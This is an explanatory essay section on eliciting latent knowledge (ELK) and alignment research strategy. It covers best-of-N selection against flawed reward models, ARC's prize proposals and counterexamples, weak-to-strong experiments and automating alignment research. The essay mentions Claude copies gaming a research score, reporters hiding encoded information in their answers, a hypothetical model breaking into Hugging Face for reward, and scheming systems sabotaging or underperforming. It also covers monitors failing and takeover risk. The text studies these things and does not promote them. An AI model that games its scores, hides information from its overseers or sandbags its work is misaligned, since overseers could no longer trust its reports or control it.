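### When the calculation doesn't apply

The result depends on how many plans the planner compares. If it compares only ten, the chance that at least one fools the reporter is about 1%. A developer who knows the reporter's error rate can therefore make the reporter safer to use by limiting the search, though this means missing some good plans.

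It also depends on the plans being independent. If the 10,000 plans were minor variations on ten basic ideas, and each idea fooled the reporter in either all its versions or none, the chance of a fooling plan would again be about 1%. But similarity could make things worse if a planner found one trick that works and then concentrated its search on variations of it. The plans it considered would no longer resemble the test questions, so the 0.1% bound wouldn't apply to them.

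A second reporter would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. If it missed only one in a thousand of the plans that fooled the first, the expected number of undetected plans would fall from ten to 0.01. But two human simulators trained on labels from the same people would probably be fooled by the same footage, so the second would add almost nothing.

Lastly, the planner has to prefer the plans that fool the reporter. If those plans scored no higher than the others, it would choose one of the ten out of 10,000 only 0.1% of the time. Whether search makes mistakes more common than they were in testing depends on what is wrong with the highest-scoring plans, which researchers have studied for reward models.

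### Searching against a learned score

Best-of-N selection is a common way to improve a chatbot's answer. The chatbot writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This resembles the planner's search, with answers in place of plans.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out which part of the score range matters. Rank all possible answers to a question by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. All N answers fall below rank u with probability uᴺ, so the winner's rank has density Nuᴺ⁻¹. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

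V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du.

If we sample 64 answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest, that answer falls in the top 1% of scores about half the time. The reward model's average accuracy is weak evidence of how good the answers in that top 1% are.

Imagine that 80% of answers are correct at every score except in the top 0.1%, where all of them are wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would barely notice, since overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 79.92%. Selection finds the problem:

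| Answers compared | Chance that the selected answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% |
| 10 | 79.2% |
| 100 | 72.4% |
| 1,000 | 29.4% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% |

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two reward models differ only in the top share δ of scores, the results of choosing among N answers can differ by at most Nδ times the range of possible quality. A fault in the top 0.1% therefore barely shows in the results until N approaches 1,000. So no finite set of answers can show that quality will keep rising once N exceeds the size of the set.

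The effect of a larger search depends on how often the score contains extreme errors. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, extreme ones are so rare that a very high score still indicates a good answer, and more search keeps helping. Under the Laplace distribution, where large errors are more common, the benefit levels off. If the distribution has heavy tails, with occasional enormous errors, the very highest scores come almost entirely from those errors, so the selected answer is no better on average than one picked at random.

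In simulations with up to 512 answers, Gui and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall when the errors had very heavy tails. With one milder heavy-tailed distribution, quality was still rising at 512. The theory implies that quality must eventually return to the level of a random answer, but the decline lay beyond the simulated range, so the measurements alone gave no reason to expect it.

Selection can do worse than chance if the errors are largest for the worst answers, even if the errors are normally distributed. The human simulator is rather similar. A vault that still holds the diamond gets a reasonable score, while an empty one might get the lowest score if the theft is obvious, or the highest if the fake footage is perfect. In one of the failures that Gui and colleagues simulated, the reward model had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so it usually scored the better of two answers higher.

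Results with real reward models were much more reassuring. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each question. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all of them involved writing code. They also had a language model write 256 answers to each of a large set of mathematics problems, which four reward models then scored. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the results showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy. One reward model failed when it was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at four answers and was about six percentage points lower at 256.

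So searching against a learned score doesn't always end badly. But these answers came from models that weren't looking for ways to fool the reward model, and 256 is a small number for an automated planner. As a safeguard, Gui and colleagues also propose using half of the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to check that the limit helps. This requires the correct answers, so it wouldn't work for questions that people can't check.

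### How much search the data can support

True quality often falls with enough optimisation. In a 2023 study, Gao and colleagues used one reward model, the "gold" model, to stand in for human judgement, and trained others to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, the gold score first rose and then stalled or fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning, in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and in selection between finished answers.

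More training data should make a reward model safer to optimise against. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much safer in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers, and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used the reward models to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of answers.

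They also derived a limit for an idealised version of the problem, in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. K measures how far selection moves the output from what the model would have produced without it. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so past some point more search can't help without more data.

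If p is 1%, the two terms are equal at the following points:

| Comparisons | Answers worth searching | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | about 35 | 2.3σ |
| 300,000 | about 16,000 | 4.2σ |

Having 500 times as much data makes a much larger search worthwhile, but it less than doubles the largest possible gain. In the experiments, the best gold score also rose roughly with the square root of log M. This curve fitted the results for the smallest reward model with an R² of 0.992, and it fitted nearly as well when the comparisons included random errors.

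For ELK, this suggests that developers should limit a planner's search partly according to how much labelled data the reporter was trained on. But the result concerns average quality when the labels come from the gold model, with or without random errors. It doesn't cover labels that are systematically wrong about the plans that matter most. If the footage fools the people labelling the plans, collecting more of their labels wouldn't make further search safer.

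A fall in average quality is also much less serious than a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system that maximises an imperfect objective will cause a catastrophe, even though random or simple behaviour would be safe. The paper considers objectives that depend only on the outcome, as the SmartVault's does.

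The paper compares a robot controlled by an untrained network with a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second will do everything in its power to achieve its objective, and the result may look nothing like the world people know. An objective that carries only a little information about what people want isn't much better than a random one. Under the paper's conditions, a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make the objective safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

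If the danger comes from competence, a good record with weak systems may only mean that they weren't competent enough to do harm. Marklund and colleagues likewise argue that alignment methods may work in a particular experiment but fail under harder conditions. However, their proof assumes a system that knows its environment and finds the best possible policy for its objective. Real planners search imperfectly, and it is an open question how close they must come to this ideal for the result to apply.

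### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only average performance over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. For a situation to be low-stakes, it must also be true, among other things, that no AI system can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training.

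Average-case evidence is much more useful when the stakes are low, because developers can wait for unusual inputs to occur and then train on them instead of having to anticipate them. The system may do badly for a while whenever its inputs change, but the total harm is small.

Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Suppose the system makes T decisions, no single decision can cost more than ρ, and new data take k decisions to affect the system. The aim is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most proportional to

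ρk√T.

The upper limit on the average loss per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T. If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant of proportionality is 1, the average loss is at most 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. Limits like this have been proved for a class of simple training problems that doesn't include neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. When one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total value at stake, so the limit is too high to be useful.

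Even at low stakes, developers need correct labels, because retraining fixes a mistake only if somebody notices it. Suppose a vault holds thousands of cheap gems, and a human simulator fails to report that a few go missing each day. If people judge by the footage, their new labels will agree with the simulator, and retraining on them will change nothing. Christiano accepts that safeguards might prevent any sudden disaster while things could still get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

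If the owner instead opened the vault once a month and counted the gems, the counts would show which reports had been false. The direct translator would fit these delayed labels better than the simulator. So for low-stakes uses, a good average record could be enough if people can eventually find out what happened and the system can't also tamper with that check.

If a system will make a billion decisions and any one of them could be catastrophic, developers can't wait for the first mistake. They would need about 58 billion error-free tests to be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe across all billion decisions is below 5%, and those tests would have to resemble the real decisions. This is why ARC is looking for ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs without sampling them.

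Developers can sometimes lower the stakes instead by giving each system control of only a few things, delaying large actions, or requiring approval from people who get their information some other way. These measures make an average result more useful because they reduce ρ, the harm that one bad decision can do. They also slow the system down, so a developer in a hurry may be tempted to drop them.

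### From today's models to stronger ones

All the measurements so far come from models that people could largely check, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons why weak-to-strong results may look better than they should. First, a superhuman model may easily imitate people, whereas pretraining never taught the student models in these experiments to imitate small language models (*imitation saliency*). Second, the students had probably read about many of the test tasks, but nobody has written down superhuman knowledge, so it may be harder to draw out of a future model (*pretraining leakage*).

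Researchers can reduce these differences. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people think, so they are much more likely to have already learned to imitate a child than to imitate GPT-2. If strong models still corrected the children's mistakes, that would be better evidence than the existing results. The experiment would still leave out mistakes that adults can't recognise.

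Another approach is to measure how results change with scale and extend the curve, which works best over short distances. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with their smallest reward model, a curve based on log M, where M is the number of comparisons, fitted almost as well as one based on √(log M) (R² of 0.990 versus 0.992), and a statistical test couldn't separate them. But if both curves pass through the same values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the √(log M) curve predicts that the improvement from 600 to a trillion will be 2.7 times the improvement from 600 to 300,000, while the log M curve predicts 3.4 times.

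That disagreement is fairly mild because both curves are smooth. The larger risk is that something new starts to matter outside the measured range, as in the simulation where quality was still rising at 512 answers. A reporter's error rate might fall steadily as models grow and learn more about the world, then rise once they can predict their supervisors' mistakes well enough to copy them. Measurements taken before the rise would show only the fall. To predict the rise, researchers would need to know why the error rate was falling and what could reverse it. They could, for example, track both how often models of different sizes are right and how easily those models learn to imitate people.

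Superhuman models may also be designed differently from current ones. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how people will build them, and that their inductive biases could be quite different. At least one safety property has already weakened from one generation to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol was, though it did better on alignment evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

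Developers can repeat their measurements on each new model before they rely on it. They can test a monitor by telling the model to do something forbidden and checking whether the monitor detects it. They can test a reporter only on questions that somebody can answer, and as models improve, those questions will cover a smaller share of what the models know.

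## Which research is likelier to give usable methods in time

Researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone knows whether ELK will be easy in practice. Theorists are betting that they can find a method on paper early enough for developers to use it, while experimenters are betting that what they learn from today's models will still be true of superhuman ones. Even a good method is of very little use if it arrives a year too late, but some bets produce something useful even when they fail.

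### The bet on theory

Christiano and colleagues see another advantage in aiming for a worst-case solution, besides the speed of testing strategies on paper. It narrows the search for a solution, if one exists, by ruling out many ideas that might work on average but couldn't possibly work in the worst case.

Theorists can also start earlier, because experimenters can't properly study some failures until their models are capable enough to show them. Christiano and colleagues worry that developers may urgently need the results soon after such experiments become straightforward.

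"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" reports that many machine-learning researchers object that theoretical alignment work lacks good feedback and is too loosely connected to the real risks. The report agrees with much of this concern. It says robust progress is very hard without something like experimental verification or proof, and it expects many questions in alignment theory to turn out to be badly posed. But it argues that the game of builder and breaker provides enough feedback, because either player can demand more detail, and an idea that nobody can make precise counts as a failure to learn from.

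Even a failed search would be quite useful. Researchers would have a list of training strategies to try quickly if experiments showed that existing methods were failing. They would know better when to distrust plans that rely on weaker AI systems, such as having AIs debate each other. They would also be better able to hand the problem over to AI systems, because people who have worked on a problem can more easily tell whether someone else is making progress on it.

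Christiano is also optimistic because he finds that, in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. In *My research methodology*, he guesses a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can think of a plausible failure. If the search fails, he expects to find simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable. But he admits that alignment is stated much less precisely than most theoretical problems, which is a reason to expect a worse success rate.

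### The bet on experiments

Experimenters get their feedback from models, and the results can be surprising. OpenAI, for example, found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Experiments can also produce methods that developers can use immediately, even if they are incomplete. General honesty finetuning still left many dishonest answers, but a developer could use it this year, whether or not anyone solves the worst-case problem.

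Christiano agrees with much of this. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming, in which case "empirical work is all that matters". He therefore wants both kinds of work to go on in parallel. Developers will eventually have to make alignment methods work in real systems, and they need practice and teams with a good record. Experiments may also turn up facts that change how people think about the problem, and it is better to learn those early.

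Christiano expects that even if someone found a really good algorithm on paper, putting it into practice would take orders of magnitude more work than the theory. People would still have to write and debug the code, collect the data, and deal with the differences between an idealised training process and a real one. He had stopped doing theory for a while to help applied work get started.

Most of his optimism doesn't depend on theory either. In the comments on his post, he told a more pessimistic reader that the new alignment technology he hoped for might remove 25–50% of the total risk. More of their disagreement came from his belief that improvised methods would probably work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. So the two camps disagree less about whether experiments are worthwhile than about how much effort to put into preparing for the case where they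 aren't enough.

### ARC's forecasts and the ELK prize

When ARC published its ELK report in December 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, meaning progress that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. He and his two coauthors had different views on these numbers, but they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 ARC would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

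The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new training strategies. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that a proposal had got past every counterexample ARC had listed so far, not that it solved ELK. ARC described a further counterexample to each main family of proposals.

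The most popular idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. The direct translator's answers contain a lot of information about what is happening in the vault, so a second AI should be able to use them to guess the predictor's internal state. A human simulator's answers add little to what the footage already shows.

A reporter can pass on information without telling the truth. It could encode the information in its phrasing or in its answers to questions that nobody can check. Twenty arbitrary yes-or-no answers can identify one of about a million internal states. Contestants tried to block this by restricting the form of the answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC replied that the footage would still leave some facts open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and that the reporter could encode its message in its answers about those. Excluding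 irrelevant questions would rule out the moon, but the footage may also leave relevant questions open, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera.

Another proposal used a series of nearly identical thefts. A robber puts a false screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. Between the ninth and tenth attempts, the direct translator's answers barely change, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

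This works if the predictor represents similar events with similar internal states, which it may not. It might describe the world in something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the description but greatly changes what it describes. The direct translator's answers would then have to change sharply in response to small changes in the predictor's internal state.

In a third family of proposals, contestants suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The first predictor is simple enough that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions, and each later reporter only has to differ slightly from the one before. ARC noted that this resembles an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that small updates are enough to keep a system honest if it was trained to be honest early on.

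To illustrate when that would work with invented numbers, suppose a human simulator takes 300 bits to describe. If each improvement to the predictor adds 10 bits to the translation, extending the translator always takes fewer bits than switching to the simulator. But if the predictor starts modelling the world in an entirely new way that takes 400 bits to translate, adding a simulator for that part takes only 300. ARC expects this to produce a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a human for the rest. Such a reporter could have an excellent record until the new kind of knowledge began to matter.

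The prize is good evidence that people can generate and criticise strategies quickly, but weaker evidence that there were many new ideas to find. The number and quality of the submissions surprised ARC, and some contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. ARC may have already mapped out most of the promising approaches, or the contestants may have thought alike because they had all started from the same report.

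### What ARC did next

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved away from searching for a better penalty or better labels. After the prize, it released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, the idea behind its heuristic arguments, and called this open problem central to its approach to ELK. It now describes its work as theoretical research on formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do.

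*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, recalls that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. The visitor found that the organisation had reorganised its work around the matching sampling principle in the past year. With that principle, researchers can run an algorithm and measure whether it beats sampling.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says this helped. One of its researchers wrote that in 2025 ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. A later ARC post describes a cycle in which the new principle led to concrete technical problems, work on those problems clarified the larger aims, and the clearer aims led to more technical progress.

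The early forecasts are hard to score against this record:

| Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| 50% that worst-case ELK is soluble (2021) | Unknown |
| 25% for progress within a year that changes the picture (2021) | Arguable: the approach changed, but no solution appeared |
| 25–50% for an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story (2021) | No such strategy so far |
| About 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time (2026) | Too early to say |

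Someone who gives an event a 25% chance expects it not to happen, so a disappointing first year would count only a little against Christiano's judgement. The 10% estimate concerns one organisation working to a deadline, while the 50% estimate has no deadline, so the 10% isn't a revision of the 50%. But five years of work have produced no training method that a developer could use to get honest answers from a superhuman model. The hope expressed in the report for the end of 2022 was too optimistic if "a clear sense of why the problem is hard" means more than a collection of counterexamples.

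### Weak-to-strong research after OpenAI's team

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which ran the weak-to-strong project, in 2024. The research continued elsewhere because the basic experiment is easy to repeat. Several groups, including Goel and colleagues, ran versions of it on openly available models, and researchers working with Anthropic had copies of Claude work on the problem.

This is an advantage over ARC's programme, which depends on a few people who understand its unusual agenda. If ARC closed, it isn't obvious who would continue the work.

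The experimenters have also produced more results, most notably the Claude copies' high score on chat preferences. But many of these results come from tasks with known answers, and one of the automated project's methods showed no clear gain when the team tried it on a much larger model. Neither programme has yet given developers a method they could trust on questions beyond human ability.

### Preparing for methods that fail together

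In 2026, Christiano still thinks existing methods will more likely than not be enough. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that current approaches to alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. His case for theory rests on what would happen if they do.

He thinks most current alignment research tries to influence how models generalise, stop them from doing harm, or detect that something is wrong. He fears that within each group, the methods would all stop working at about the same time. Very capable models might do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details. Monitoring would fail once people couldn't recognise a harmful action even when an AI system pointed it out, because they couldn't tell a true warning from a false one. Better detection would show that there was a problem but wouldn't fix it.

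Suppose developers have ten methods, each with a 75% chance of working on superhuman models. If the methods failed independently, the chance of all ten failing would be about one in a million. If they all depend on the same fact about how models generalise, they fail together, and the chance is 25%. Adding an eleventh method that depends on the same fact leaves the chance at 25%, while adding a theoretical method that doesn't depend on it lowers the chance to 22.5%, even if that method has only a 10% chance of working.

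Real methods fall between these extremes, so the strength of the argument depends on how strongly their failures are correlated, which nobody has measured. The experiments on ELK give some reason to doubt that the correlation is total, because probes, unsupervised searches and prompting did well and badly on different tasks. But the models tested weren't trying to defeat all the methods at once.

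Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He doesn't give a full calculation, but invented numbers can produce the same result. If success would halve the risk, and the work raises the chance of success from 6% to 10%, the new risk is

20% × (1 − 0.04 × 0.5) = 19.6%.

These are one person's judgements, and he runs the organisation they favour. ARC's approach does have the merit that people may find out fairly soon if it fails. Christiano thinks that, in that case, there is a significant probability of learning this within six to twelve months, since the approach now rests on specific technical claims.

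Some researchers would rather wait for existing methods to fail and learn from the failures. Christiano doubts that they would learn much. In his view, a model that breaks into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get a higher reward differs from one that tries to take over a government mainly in how capable it is. His argument is reasonable about motive but less convincing about ELK. Whether a reporter translates or simulates may depend on which concepts a model has and how prominent they are, and researchers could learn this from a detailed record of failures.

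He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, and that his earlier writing underrated such work. He doesn't want most people to do what ARC does, and asks only for "a bit of effort" on the most promising new methods.

### Which research AI systems can take over

AI systems now do some of this research, so its speed no longer depends only on how fast people work. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith argues that people should first aim for AI systems that can safely do such research as well as the best human experts. These systems should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and they could then help with the remaining research.

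The main obstacle he discusses is evaluation. People can train and improve a system much more easily on tasks where they can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes research that people judge by a number, research they judge as they judge ordinary science, and "conceptual" research, where all they can do is think and argue. Formal proof makes evaluation easier wherever it applies. Work on ELK includes all of these:

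| How people judge the work | Example from research on ELK |
|---|---|
| A score | Raising PGR, or estimating a network's output more accurately than sampling |
| Further experiments | Explaining why larger students copy fewer mistakes |
| Checking a proof | Bounding a student's error by its disagreement with its supervisor |
| Thought and argument | Deciding whether a story about a future model's failure is plausible |

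Carlsmith names weak-to-strong generalization as an example of the first kind. The Claude copies' results show how far automation can go when there is a score, but the copies also tried to game it.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles ordinary science, because people have a good record of judging that kind of work and companies have strong reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in biology and other fields. He is more worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and forecasters often disagree for a very long time. But he says conceptual research could be easier to automate than experiments, since nobody has to wait for results, and he has already found AI systems helpful for thinking through conceptual questions.

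ARC's original game is mostly thought and argument. An AI system could produce thousands of training strategies and counterexamples, but people would still have to decide which counterexamples were plausible, and they didn't always agree even when people wrote them. ARC's later work is much easier to hand over to AI. A computer can compare an algorithm's estimates with the right answers, as in ARC's public contest to improve its estimation algorithms, and mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and the organisation is hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible.

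AI systems can't so easily settle whether the mathematics would solve the original problem. A correct theorem about random networks doesn't by itself show whether an explanation of a trained model would reveal that its reporter simulates a human. Someone has to judge whether ARC has chosen the right conjectures, and that judgement is still conceptual.

The part of the work that remains for people limits how much automation helps. Imagine two projects that would each take people twelve months. In the first, AI systems can do all but half a month of the work, ten times as fast, so the project takes

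11.5 / 10 + 0.5 = 1.65 months.

In the second, people must spend three months deciding whether the results mean anything, so it takes

9 / 10 + 3 = 3.9 months.

Even if the AI systems became a hundred times as fast as people, the second project would take more than three months. Cheaper and faster AI labour therefore helps experiments with clear scores and theory with checkable results more than it helps arguments about which failures are plausible.

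Carlsmith expects automated experiments to help with conceptual work too. AI systems could run many tests to find which methods of checking research are reliable, and people could then use the best ones on conceptual questions. He is cautiously optimistic that getting expert-level AI researchers won't itself require major conceptual advances.

Where people can't judge a piece of research directly, they have to judge the system that produced it. They need to know whether a system that does honest work on tasks they can check will also do it on tasks they can't. This is very close to the question about reporters in ELK. A research AI trained on human approval might learn to write proposals that experts find convincing, whether or not the proposals are sound, much as the human simulator learns to report what a viewer would believe. The problem is smaller than full ELK, because the research only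 has to be as good as the best human work, and people have more experience evaluating such work than evaluating superhuman plans.

A scheming system would be worse, because it could sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. Carlsmith thinks people should look for another plan first, but that they could in principle still use such a system, only as a temporary measure, for work they can check very thoroughly.

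Christiano is less confident that AI systems that can do research will arrive in time to rescue a failing approach. He expects people in a crisis to focus mostly on immediate threats. The AI systems might still do poor conceptual work that only looks good in the short term, and having thousands of them doesn't help much with steps that must happen one after another. Even if they produced a good solution in an unfamiliar area, people might take too long to understand it well enough to trust it. So he thinks some of the conceptual work is worth doing now.

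### Short and long timelines

If superhuman systems are close, theorists have little time to find a new idea, and developers have even less time to make it usable. Suppose a theoretical programme has a 4% chance of success each year, and developers then need two years to put the result into practice. With three years left, the programme has one year to find a result, and so a 4% chance of succeeding in time. With twelve years left, it has ten years and a chance of about a third, so a deadline four times as far away makes success about eight times as likely.

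Experimental methods need less time, and short timelines also make today's experiments more relevant. Carlsmith points out that if timelines are short, the first models able to automate most expert work will probably have similar architectures and training to current ones. He thinks current models are quite unlikely to be scheming, and he would expect the same of sufficiently similar successors. Over a longer period, developers may change how they build models, and more of the old measurements would need repeating.

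Short timelines don't rule out theory. If methods fail only when models become very capable, there may be no time to start theoretical work then. Christiano thinks a description of advanced AI he wrote in 2016 fits the systems of 2026 well, and he expects the changes between those systems and broadly superhuman ones to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. That makes it more plausible that people can prepare methods in advance.

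Governments and companies might also gain time by slowing AI development. Christiano expects this to add months or years, not decades, and thinks even dramatic evidence of danger probably wouldn't lead to a four-year delay. Carlsmith considers extra time extremely valuable even once AI systems can do alignment research, because trying to finish that research while AI capabilities are advancing very fast would be dangerous. A delay would help both theorists and experimenters, but experimenters could run a great many experiments in a year, which may be too little time for theorists to find one new idea.
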